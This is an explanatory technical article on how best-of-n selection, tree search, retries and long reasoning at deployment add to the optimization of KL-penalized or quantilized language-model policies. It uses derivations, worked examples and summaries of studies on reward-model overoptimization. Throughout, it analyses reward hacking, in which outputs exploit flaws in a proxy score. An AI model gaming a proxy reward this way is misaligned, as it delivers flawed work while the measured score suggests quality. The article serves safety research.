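# How search at deployment adds to the optimization of a regularized policy

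## What does a training penalty limit, and what does search at deployment do?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and it answers a prompt by drawing one continuation at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call such a rule for choosing outputs a policy. Developers usually train a model to imitate good examples, then train it further with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Because the score only approximates what the developers want, optimizing it too strongly produces outputs that score well but are bad. Developers therefore limit how far reinforcement learning can move the policy from the one learned by imitation.

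That limit applies during training, but a deployed model usually runs inside a larger system. The system may draw a hundred answers and keep the best-scoring one, explore a tree of partial solutions, retry after a failed check, or let the model reason for pages before it answers. Each of these methods can add optimization toward a high score that the training limit does not measure.

### Two rewards and a trusted starting point

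The proxy reward is the computable score that training or selection maximizes. It may come from a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer), a verifier such as a proof checker, or a suite of software tests. It only approximates the true reward, which is the quality people want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between the two to scarce human-labelled data and the difficulty of turning goals like helpfulness or safety into numbers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) explains that a reward model is fairly accurate on typical answers but much less so on atypical ones, where a high score may reflect formatting or some other surface pattern.

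The reference policy is the trusted starting model, usually produced by the imitation step. "Trusted" here means only that the model's ordinary outputs are tolerable and that the proxy reward scores them roughly correctly.

To say how far a new policy has moved from the reference, start with a single output. Its density ratio is how many times likelier it has become, so an answer that goes from 5% to 20% has a density ratio of 4. KL divergence averages the natural logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs, and its unit is the nat:

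KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the reference, and y ranges over possible outputs. The coverage coefficient is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π, without the logarithm. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

The coverage coefficient converts the reward model's error on familiar outputs into a limit on its error on new ones. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference policy's outputs, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error on the new policy's outputs is at most 0.1 times the square root of the coverage coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that any method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model will, in some case, fall short of a comparison policy by at least a quarter of that product. At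 an error of 0.1 and a coverage coefficient of 100, that shortfall is at least 0.25.

### The KL penalty

The usual limit is a price on divergence. In the form that Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, give for reinforcement learning from human feedback, training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the proxy reward, E the average over the policy's outputs, and β the price of one nat. The best policy has a closed form:

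π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The solution multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof that this solution is optimal. For any candidate policy, the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the candidate's KL divergence from the solution. KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest at the solution itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula covers preference scores and automatic correctness checks, though practical algorithms only approximate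 the objective behind it.

In an invented example with β set to 1, a prompt has three possible answers. Answers A and B are correct. Answer C is wrong, but it is long and confident, and the reward model gives such answers higher scores.

| Answer | Reference policy | Proxy reward | exp(r/β) | Trained policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, terse | 70% | 0 | 1.00 | 40% | 0.57 |
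| B: correct, fuller | 25% | 1 | 2.72 | 39% | 1.55 |
| C: wrong, confident | 5% | 2 | 7.39 | 21% | 4.22 |

The trained policy has an average proxy reward of 0.81, a divergence of 0.25 nats and a coverage coefficient of 1.73. Its objective is 0.56, compared with 0.35 for the reference policy. Always answering C would give the full proxy reward of 2 but a divergence of 3.00 nats, for an objective of −1.00. The penalty therefore stops the policy from collapsing onto the flawed answer, but that answer still becomes four times as common, because the formula contains no information about which answers are wrong. Halving β raises C's probability to 52%.

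According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's errors are small. But KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, so making a rare output much more likely can increase it very little. Suppose training raises the probability of a flawed output from one in a million to one in a thousand and rescales the probabilities of all other outputs proportionally. The flawed output is now a thousand times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats. The coverage coefficient is more sensitive and doubles from 1 to 2.

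Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. When reward-model errors cause those tails, such policies may be no better than the reference in true reward. The scores of the two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, so this result may not apply to the reward models of that time. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also conclude in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop overfitting to the reward model, and they replace it with a chi-squared penalty.

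### Pessimism and quantilizers

Pessimism changes the score instead of pricing the distance. Before anything maximizes the proxy reward, the designer subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

r(y) − λ · u(y)

The term u estimates the reward model's uncertainty about output y, and λ sets the weight of that uncertainty. If answer C above has an uncertainty of 1.5 and B has 0.2, then with λ at 1 their scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and B wins. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the sign of the adjustment depends on the setting. A learner that can still collect data should raise its estimates where it is unsure, because trying those actions gives it new information, while a learner with a fixed dataset should lower them. The hard part is estimating u. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat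 a large prediction error as a sign that an answer is atypical.

A quantilizer gives up on finding the best output. It samples at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by proxy reward:

π(y) = π₀(y) / q for outputs in the top fraction q, and 0 for the rest

An output that straddles the top-q boundary gets a partial share, and no density ratio can exceed 1/q. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, motivates the idea with a system that is told to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. In the three-answer example, a 0.1-quantilizer returns B half the time and C half the time. This result depends heavily on the reference policy, under which C was already common enough to fill half of the top tenth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the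 method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where the trusted heap would come from.

The cap guarantees that if the reference policy's outputs do hidden harm k on average, a q-quantilizer's outputs do at most k/q on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this is the best available guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only boundedly good, and that it fails otherwise. Quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimizers in all three of the paper's simulated games, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one.

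### What a deployed system adds

All of these limits can be built into training. The trained policy is the model after regularized training, sampled once. Users rarely use it in that form. Balashankar and colleagues represent whatever happens at deployment as a map from the trained policy's distribution over outputs to another distribution. The deployed system is the trained policy together with that map, and four kinds of map matter most.

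Best-of-n is the simplest search method. The system draws n outputs, scores each with the proxy reward and returns the highest-scoring one. This optimizes the same kind of score that training did, often from the same reward model.

Tree search optimizes a score for unfinished answers. The system extends several partial solutions, drops the lowest-scoring ones and extends the rest again. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes the score as either a process reward model, which grades individual steps, or a cruder signal such as perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. Best-of-n is the special case of a tree one level deep.

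With repeated attempts, the system checks the model's output, returns the result to the model and asks it to try again. For example, code that fails its tests goes back with the error messages. The score is whatever the check measures, and the loop usually stops at the first output that passes, whether or not it solves the problem. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) places this kind of iterative refinement at the simple end of a range that extends to tree search.

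Long reasoning is harder to classify. The model writes out candidate approaches, judges them and abandons some before it answers, so any score being optimized is the model's own judgment of its work, not one computed by an outside program. Long reasoning is also a partial exception to what follows, because the KL penalty covered the reasoning text if training included it in the output. The penalty did not cover reasoning that the deployed system adds beyond the lengths seen in training.

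Otherwise the accounting is simple. The objective E[r] − β · KL compares the trained policy, sampled once, with the reference policy, sampled once. It has no term for the number of samples, the depth of the tree or the number of retries, so a developer can raise any of them after training and the measured divergence stays exactly where it was. Even the objective that Balashankar and colleagues propose, which rewards a policy for how well it does after search, still measures divergence before search. A designer who has settled on a conservatism budget, meaning the total departure from the reference policy that they are willing to allow, therefore cannot read off from the training penalty how much of it the deployed system uses. (Best-of-n has a KL cost of its own, which can be calculated.)

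A rare flaw shows how much can go uncounted. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains an error that happens to earn the top proxy score. If a single draw has the flaw with probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and best-of-n returns it whenever they do not:

P(flaw returned) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.001, one draw returns the flaw 0.1% of the time, best-of-10 about 1%, best-of-100 about 9.5% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. These rates hold even if the trained policy is identical to the reference, when the divergence is zero and the limit is as tight as it can be. A quantilizer's cap also doesn't limit search applied afterward. A 0.1-quantilizer returns this flaw 1% of the time, as its guarantee allows, but best-of-100 on top of the quantilizer returns it about 63% of the time.

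Selection also raises true reward at first. An output's proxy quantile is its position, from 0 to 1, when the reference policy's outputs are ranked by proxy reward. The flawed outputs are those above 0.999. Suppose that below that point the proxy ranks outputs perfectly, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that flawed outputs are worth 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) · 0.999ⁿ. It starts at 0.50 for one draw, peaks at 0.94 for 31 draws and falls to 0.37 by 1,000, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the amount of selection beyond which true reward falls although proxy reward still rises. In this example the threshold is 31 draws, where the system returns a flawed output only about 3% of the time.

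## How do the effects of training and of selection add up?

In the three-answer example, training with the KL penalty raised the share of the wrong answer C from 5% to 21%. Best-of-4 on the untrained reference policy raises it to 19%, because at least one of the four draws is C with probability 1 − 0.95⁴. Best-of-4 on the trained policy returns C 61% of the time.

Training alone produces a divergence of 0.25 nats from the reference policy and best-of-4 alone produces 0.46, but the two combined produce 1.58, about 0.9 more than the sum. The excess arises because both stages favour the same outputs.

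### How far selection alone moves a policy

By definition, the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly over the proxy quantile u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns an output below u only if all n draws fall below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. The returned output therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at u. Because the reference policy's density is 1 everywhere, this is also the density ratio. The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

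KL(best-of-n ‖ π₀) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient | Mean proxy quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 8.3 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 128 | 0.996 |

The divergence grows by at most 0.69 nats each time n doubles, while the coverage coefficient, n²/(2n − 1), grows almost in proportion to n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as if it were exact. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better output's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 4.55 nats at n = 256 and keeps growing as n increases.

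The formula fails there because the draws repeat, and drawing the best output again changes nothing. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers, δ is usually tiny. If δ is one in a million and n is 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The error can be large for one-word answers.

Tied scores have the same effect. Suppose a verifier only passes or fails an output, 10% of the reference policy's outputs pass, and the system picks at random among those that do. Selection can then move the policy by at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however many outputs the system draws, because it can at most remove the failures. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the bound also holds with ties. His proof uses the data-processing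 inequality, by which applying the same function to two random quantities cannot move their distributions farther apart. He also shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the scores vary continuously.

### Selection on top of training

Training changes how the outputs are spread over the proxy quantile. Let f(u) be the trained policy's density at u, and F(u) the share of its outputs at or below u. Best-of-n returns an output at or below u with probability F(u)ⁿ, so the deployed system has density

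g(u) = n · f(u) · F(u)ⁿ⁻¹

The logarithm of g splits into two parts:

ln g(u) = ln[n · F(u)ⁿ⁻¹] + ln f(u)

The total divergence is the average of ln g over the outputs that the system returns. In the first part, F(u) is an output's rank among the trained policy's own outputs. Its average is therefore the same best-of-n divergence as before, which leaves

total KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n + average of ln f over the selected outputs

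The training divergence is also an average of ln f, but over the trained policy's ordinary outputs. If training made high-scoring outputs more likely, then ln f is larger on average among the selected outputs than among ordinary ones, and the total divergence exceeds the sum of the training and selection divergences.

This derivation covers only movement along the proxy quantile, but training also changes things the score does not measure, such as style. The same split holds for whole outputs if the density ratio π(y)/π₀(y) replaces f(u). A developer can estimate that term directly, because both models assign a probability to every answer the system returns.

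The extra amount has a simple form when f is proportional to exp(λu). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that a policy of this shape has the highest possible win rate against the reference policy for its KL divergence. For such a policy ln f is λu plus a constant, so

total KL = training KL + best-of-n KL + λ × (rise in mean proxy quantile)

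Take λ = 5 and n = 16. Their closed formulas give the trained policy a mean proxy quantile of 0.807 and a divergence of 0.65 nats, about the same as best-of-4. Best-of-16 on top raises the mean quantile to 0.988. The rise is 0.181, and five times that is 0.90, so the total is

0.65 + 1.84 + 0.90 = 3.39 nats

The simple sum would have been 2.49. To move the reference policy 3.39 nats by selection alone would take about 80 draws.

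For policies of this shape, the extra term is at most (n − 1)/n, so the sum is too low by less than one nat. The error can be much larger for other shapes, as the rare-flaw example below shows.

### Selection on a policy that imitates selection

Best-of-n requires n samples for every answer, so some developers train a policy to reproduce the results of best-of-m in a single draw, which is called distillation. If the imitation is perfect, then F(u) = uᵐ. Applying best-of-n to the distilled policy gives (uᵐ)ⁿ = uⁿᵐ, which is exactly best-of-(nm) on the reference policy. The training method in *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) relies on this identity.

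With m and n both at 16, the system draws only 16 answers, but its selection is as strong as best-of-256. Its divergence is 4.55 nats, while two separate steps of 1.84 would add up to 3.67. The gap is much wider for the coverage coefficient, which is 8.3 for each stage alone and 128 for the combined system, nearly twice the product of the two stages' coefficients. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1 on the reference policy's outputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on its average error rises from 0.29 for one stage to 1.13 for both.

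The result from Sessa and colleagues also lets us express this as a change in the KL penalty coefficient β. They show that best-of-n is the best policy under a KL penalty when the reward is the logarithm of the proxy quantile and β is 1/(n − 1). The distilled best-of-16 policy therefore corresponds to β = 1/15. Running best-of-16 on top of it makes the system behave like a policy trained with β = 1/255. Selection reduces the effective β by a factor of 17 without any change to training.

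Their method deliberately applies the identity by distilling best-of-2 into a policy, making that policy the new starting point, and repeating, so that eight rounds would amount to best-of-256. On a summarization task, the reward levelled off for policies that imitated one fixed best-of-N. With repeated distillation, the reward kept rising, and so did the KL divergence from the original reference policy.

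Any training in rounds can drift this way if each round measures distance from its own start. If four rounds each distil best-of-4, each moves the policy 0.64 nats from where that round began. These distances add up to 2.55 nats, but the policy ends at best-of-256, which is 4.55 nats from the original. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested a version of this with a small language model. In some of its setups, each round continued from the previous policy and penalized KL divergence from that policy. The score also changed between rounds, because each round collected new preference data and retrained the reward model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after four rounds in every setup. Starting each round from the original policy was robust, while policies that continued from an overoptimized one often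 failed to recover.

### When selection uses a different score

Suppose selection uses a different score from the one training maximizes, and that score is statistically independent of how much training changed each output's probability. The selected outputs then have the same average ln f as the trained policy's ordinary outputs, so the extra term is zero and the two divergences add exactly. With λ = 5 and n = 16, the total is 2.49 nats.

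If the scores used for training and selection conflict, the total distance from the reference policy is less than the sum of their separate effects. In the extreme case, selection picks the output with the lowest proxy reward out of 16. The selected outputs then have a mean proxy quantile of 0.38, and the system is 0.37 nats from the reference policy. The trained policy without selection is 0.65 nats away, so this selection undoes part of the training.

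Real systems often use related scores for training and selection. A developer may train on one reward model and select with a newer one, or train on tests and select with a model that reads the code. Two reward models that learn from similar data probably share many errors, so outputs that one overrates will often rank high with the other. The divergences therefore may not add exactly, even when the two scores come from different models.

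### What a small penalty can hide

Take the flaw that appears in one output in 1,000 and earns the top proxy score. Suppose training raises its rate to one in 100 and scales down all other outputs proportionally. The training divergence is

0.01 · ln 10 + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

If a rare flaw appears in each sample with probability p, best-of-n returns it with a probability close to 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ. This depends only on the product np, so raising p tenfold has the same effect as drawing ten times as many samples. If training raises p from 0.001 to 0.01, the system needs 100 draws instead of 1,000 to return the flaw 63% of the time.

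Best-of-100 moves any policy by at most 3.62 nats, and the shift measured during the training run was 0.014 nats, so adding the two stages gives 3.63. The true total is 5.07 nats, because 63% of the selected outputs contain the flaw and training made each of those ten times likelier. Training therefore contributes 1.46 nats to the deployed system, about a hundred times the shift measured during the run.

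### Selection on top of a quantilizer

A q-quantilizer limits the density ratio to 1/q, so it should stop training from concentrating on a rare flaw as in the last example. Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times likelier, so it raises this limit to n/q. If harm is never negative and averages k under the reference policy, each draw from the quantilizer does at most k/q harm on average. The draw that best-of-n returns cannot do more harm than all n draws together, so it does at most n·k/q harm on average.

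A 0.1-quantilizer alone guarantees at most 10 times the reference policy's average harm, and adding best-of-16 raises that bound to 160 times. A single draw from a quantilizer that samples from about the top 0.6% has the same bound.

The bound is fairly tight when the harmful outputs rank highest. If each flawed output counts as a harm of 1, the one-in-1,000 flaw has an average harm of 0.001. The bound for best-of-100 on a 0.1-quantilizer is 1,000 times that, or 1, compared with the 63% rate at which it returns a flawed output.

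The same system looks less extreme when measured by KL divergence. A q-quantilizer raises the probability of every output it keeps by the same factor, so ln f is constant over those outputs and the extra term is zero. A 0.1-quantilizer with best-of-16 is therefore at most 2.30 + 1.84 = 4.14 nats from the reference policy, but best-of-16 still makes the worst-case harm sixteen times as large.

### Experiments that combined training and selection

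According to the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), best-of-n works naturally on models already trained on human preferences, but it can also worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early test of combining training with selection. The team first trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web, using imitation of human demonstrations. They then either ran reinforcement learning against a reward model, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy, or sampled up to 64 answers and returned the one that the reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred best-of-64 to imitation alone 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement-learning policy to imitation alone 58% of the time. Doing both gave little improvement over selection alone, so the team left reinforcement learning out of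 its main models.

Nakano and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Both stages optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, and reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied, so selection has less to choose from. They also note that they had trained the reward model mostly on outputs from imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been harder to exploit by selection than by reinforcement learning. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

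A year later, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind got a better result from combining training and selection. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, they trained a dialogue agent named Sparrow with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. At deployment, Sparrow drew eight answers, four with evidence from a web search and four without, and returned the one with the best combined score from two reward models. One predicted which answers people would prefer, and the other predicted whether an answer broke a rule. Of all the systems they compared, reinforcement learning with best-of-8 did best both on human preference and on resistance to people who tried to make it break rules. Selection improved human preference for the prompted, imitation-trained and reinforcement-learning models.

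Several differences might explain why the combination helped Sparrow and not WebGPT. Sparrow selected among 8 answers, while WebGPT selected among as many as 64. Sparrow's selection step also decided whether to show evidence, a choice left to the model when only one answer is sampled, and it scored answers on rule-breaking as well as preference. Both systems are small and old by current standards.

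The most recent test, Bhatnagar's *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), compared the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning under a small KL penalty. It used 398 new prompts that asked for particular objects, colours, counts or positions. With a perfect selector, which finds a correct image whenever the draws include one, the base model needed about 8 images to match a single image from the trained model. Selection with a practical selector, a vision-language model used to check whether an image fits the prompt, improved the trained model's results too.

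The figure of 8 is an average over very different prompts. On the four-fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, a person looking through three images from the base model found a correct one about as often as a single image from the trained model was correct. On the rest, a person found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. In a system that combines training and selection, the number of extra draws that would match the effect of training therefore depends on the prompt.

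Bhatnagar's results also show why the combination is hard to measure. In his planned test, best-of-16 on the base model scored 9.3 points below a single image from the trained model. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, an object detector similar to the reward used in training and a vision-language model similar to the selector. In two checks by human raters, the gap was only 5.5 and 6.5 points. The detector exaggerated the trained model's lead because it missed more of the base model's correct images. The vision-language judge accepted more of the selector's mistakes, and its scores showed no gap. A judge that resembles the score used at one stage can overstate that stage's benefit, so human checks of the selected outputs are the safer measure.

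### Does lost diversity blunt selection?

If a trained policy gives nearly the same answer every time, choosing among 16 answers is hardly better than drawing one. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) surveys earlier studies and concludes that reinforcement learning on preferences consistently reduces variety in wording, syntax and ideas.

The usual KL penalty does not prevent this. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to solve database problems in five styles. After reinforcement learning with the standard KL penalty, most of its outputs were in one style. Such a collapse adds little to the penalty. If the five styles were equally common, always using one of them would add ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The model kept much more of its variety when the penalty used the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference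 policy's outputs. That divergence becomes infinite if the trained policy drops a style altogether.

In several tests, the loss mattered under heavy sampling. Most of these tests measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. This corresponds to best-of-k with a perfect selector.

- Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and tested it on 120 competition mathematics problems. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. But 16 answers from the trained model began in only 3.2 different ways on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The researchers then built a hybrid that used the trained model's word choice at about 4% of positions and sampled from the base model elsewhere. It nearly matched the trained model on one attempt, and at 256 attempts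 it solved 67.5% of the problems to the trained model's 61.4%. It runs both models at every step, so the comparison is not at equal cost.
- A theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning solved no additional theorems when researchers raised the number of attempts from 32 to 64, according to *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026). Prompts that suggested different proof structures kept finding new proofs.
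- *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contains a comparison of two models with the same single-attempt accuracy after reinforcement learning. The one that had first learned to keep distinct approaches apart pulled ahead from the second attempt.
- In a test that cost about three dollars, reported in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's single-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. This is weak evidence, since the drop is small.

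*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) cites several further studies in which models trained only by imitation did better under heavy sampling than models trained by reinforcement learning. Such results have led other researchers to train for performance after selection. Balashankar and colleagues do this in InfAlign, and *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does it for best-of-n.

Other results go the opposite way. Bhatnagar gave the base and trained image models up to 128 attempts per prompt. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model never solved, while the base model solved 3 that the trained model never solved. When he gave the base model 1,024 attempts on those 20 prompts, it solved half of them. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to write programs that draw pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the best-of-n score at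 every n measured, but the lead shrank as n grew. By extrapolation, the lead would disappear only between a million and a hundred million samples, but this estimate extends a straight line far beyond the data, so the exact number means little. The paper also cites earlier work on mathematics by Yue and colleagues (2025), in which the base model caught up within 100 to 1,000 samples.

The effect of training on selection therefore depends on the task. When the base model could already find the answers, training seems to make some of them more frequent at the expense of others, and selection then improves results less. Training helps selection on tasks where the base model almost never succeeded, because it makes the model produce solutions that selection can pick.

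Lost diversity protects against flaws less than these results might suggest, because pass@k measures success with a perfect selector, and a deployed system has only a proxy reward. Suppose a trained policy gives the same correct answer 90% of the time, and 1% of its outputs contain a flaw that earns the top proxy score. Selection would add little to the quality of its answers, but best-of-100 would still return a flawed output 63% of the time. Selection picks the highest-scoring output even if such outputs are rare, so this risk depends far more on how often the flaw occurs than on how varied the ordinary answers are.

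### The objection that ln n is small

Reinforcement learning can move a policy 30 nats or more from its reference. Selecting the best of n draws moves it by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is only 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. Selection alone would need more than 10¹³ draws to reach 30 nats. On this view, search at deployment adds little to the movement from training.

The trouble with this objection is that a total in nats doesn't show which outputs have become more likely. A policy that opens every answer with a phrase the reference policy uses once in 1,000 answers has moved 6.9 nats by that change alone, even if the rest of the answer is just as good as before. Suppose training moves the policy 30 nats through harmless style changes unrelated to the rare flaw, and 0.014 nats by raising the flaw's rate from 0.1% to 1%. Best-of-100 then raises the total from about 30 nats to about 35.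 Selection has added only a sixth to the total, but users now see the flaw 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a single draw.

Gui and colleagues found a similar weakness in their experiments. The measured KL divergence often corresponded poorly to features of the text that people would notice, and did not reflect large differences in response length.

The objection holds for policies that training has already pushed to the top of the proxy reward. If training alone makes the flaw appear in 90% of outputs, selection can add at most 10 percentage points, and the training is the main problem. Selecting from n draws can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the policy that produced the draws, while the KL penalty sets no such limit. Sixteen draws from the reference policy can therefore make a rare flaw at most 16 times as common. But training may already have made the flaw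 1,000 times as common as it was under the reference policy, which a small KL divergence does not rule out, and selecting from 16 draws of the trained policy can multiply that increase by up to 16.

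## When does more selection make the true outcome worse?

To find the point where more selection starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true reward of the selected outputs, which on most tasks only people can judge. Collecting human judgments for thousands of draws and many reward models costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the true reward.

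Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. The team fitted a curve to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward is

best-of-n: d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β·ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon further optimization undoes the gain. Both change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and true reward peaked higher with larger proxies. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it still predicted the gold score when they tested it on up to 60,000.

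The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so the gain falls to zero at twice the d of the peak, which is four times the divergence. Suppose the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 148 draws. The system then keeps 95% of the peak gain at 1,000 draws and 66% at 60,000, and it loses all of it only at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. A developer who overshoots this kind of peak loses little at first. The rare-flaw example above declines much faster, because the top-scoring outputs there are worthless rather than slightly overrated.

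Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Policies at the same divergence had the same gold score whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the peak gold score. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team tested this in one setting and warned that the result might be sensitive to training details. If it holds more generally, a developer who uses the penalty to stop training just short of the peak leaves little room for further selection before the gold score starts to fall.

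The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that the location of the peak depends more on the reward model than on the policy. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe number of nats for one method is a poor guide to the safe number for the other.

### Where the turning point comes from

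Khalaf and colleagues explain the rise and fall by treating true reward as a function of the proxy quantile. Let r(u) be the average true reward of outputs at quantile u. Best-of-n returns outputs with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is the average of r(u) under that density. Differentiating with respect to n gives the condition for the hacking threshold:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

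The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n moves probability from outputs below that quantile to outputs above it. This dividing quantile is 0.90 for 10 draws and 0.99 for 100. At the threshold, the true reward gained above it exactly cancels the true reward lost below it. Equivalently, true reward is no longer correlated with the logarithm of the proxy quantile among the outputs that best-of-n returns.

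If a fraction p of outputs is worthless but earns the top proxy scores, the threshold number of draws n satisfies n(n + 1) ≈ 1/p, so it is roughly 1/√p. A flaw in one output in 1,000 gives a threshold of 31 draws, as before, and a flaw in one in a million gives about 1,000. Making the flaw a hundred times rarer therefore raises the threshold only tenfold.

The number of draws beyond which more selection lowers expected true reward depends on how bad the top-scoring outputs are, as well as how many are bad. Suppose true reward rises linearly from zero with the proxy quantile up to 0.95, then falls at the same rate. Expected true reward peaks at about 32 draws. If outputs above 0.95 have zero true reward instead, it peaks at 4.

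Khalaf and colleagues sort the possible curves into four regimes, according to how true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking.

| Regime | True reward at the lowest quantiles | True reward at the highest quantiles | Effect of more draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises | rises | always helps |
| Reward hacking | rises | falls | helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | harms, then helps |
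| Immediate decline | falls | falls | always harms |

In practice, the slope at the bottom is a weak guide. If true reward rises only over the lowest 1% of outputs and falls after that, the case falls under reward hacking in the table, yet even a second draw lowers the average true reward. For small n, it is more useful to check whether proxy quantile and true reward are positively correlated over the reference policy's ordinary outputs, because best-of-2 beats a single draw on average exactly when they are.

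Their main theorem holds that the curve either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point, for any bounded true reward. That is too strong. The proof takes a rule about fixed functions and applies it to a function that itself changes with n. A counterexample is r(u) = u − u³⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, which describes a proxy that ranks most outputs well and finds the very best ones, but overrates a band just below the top. Best-of-n then earns

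n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 30) + n/(n + 1000)

This curve rises to 0.70 at 6 draws, falls to 0.29 at about 170 and rises again to 0.91 by 10,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy quantile rises, which covers the usual assumption that true reward rises with the proxy up to a point and then falls. For a real reward model, though, one observed fall doesn't prove that the curve will keep falling, nor does a rise at small n prove that it has only one peak.

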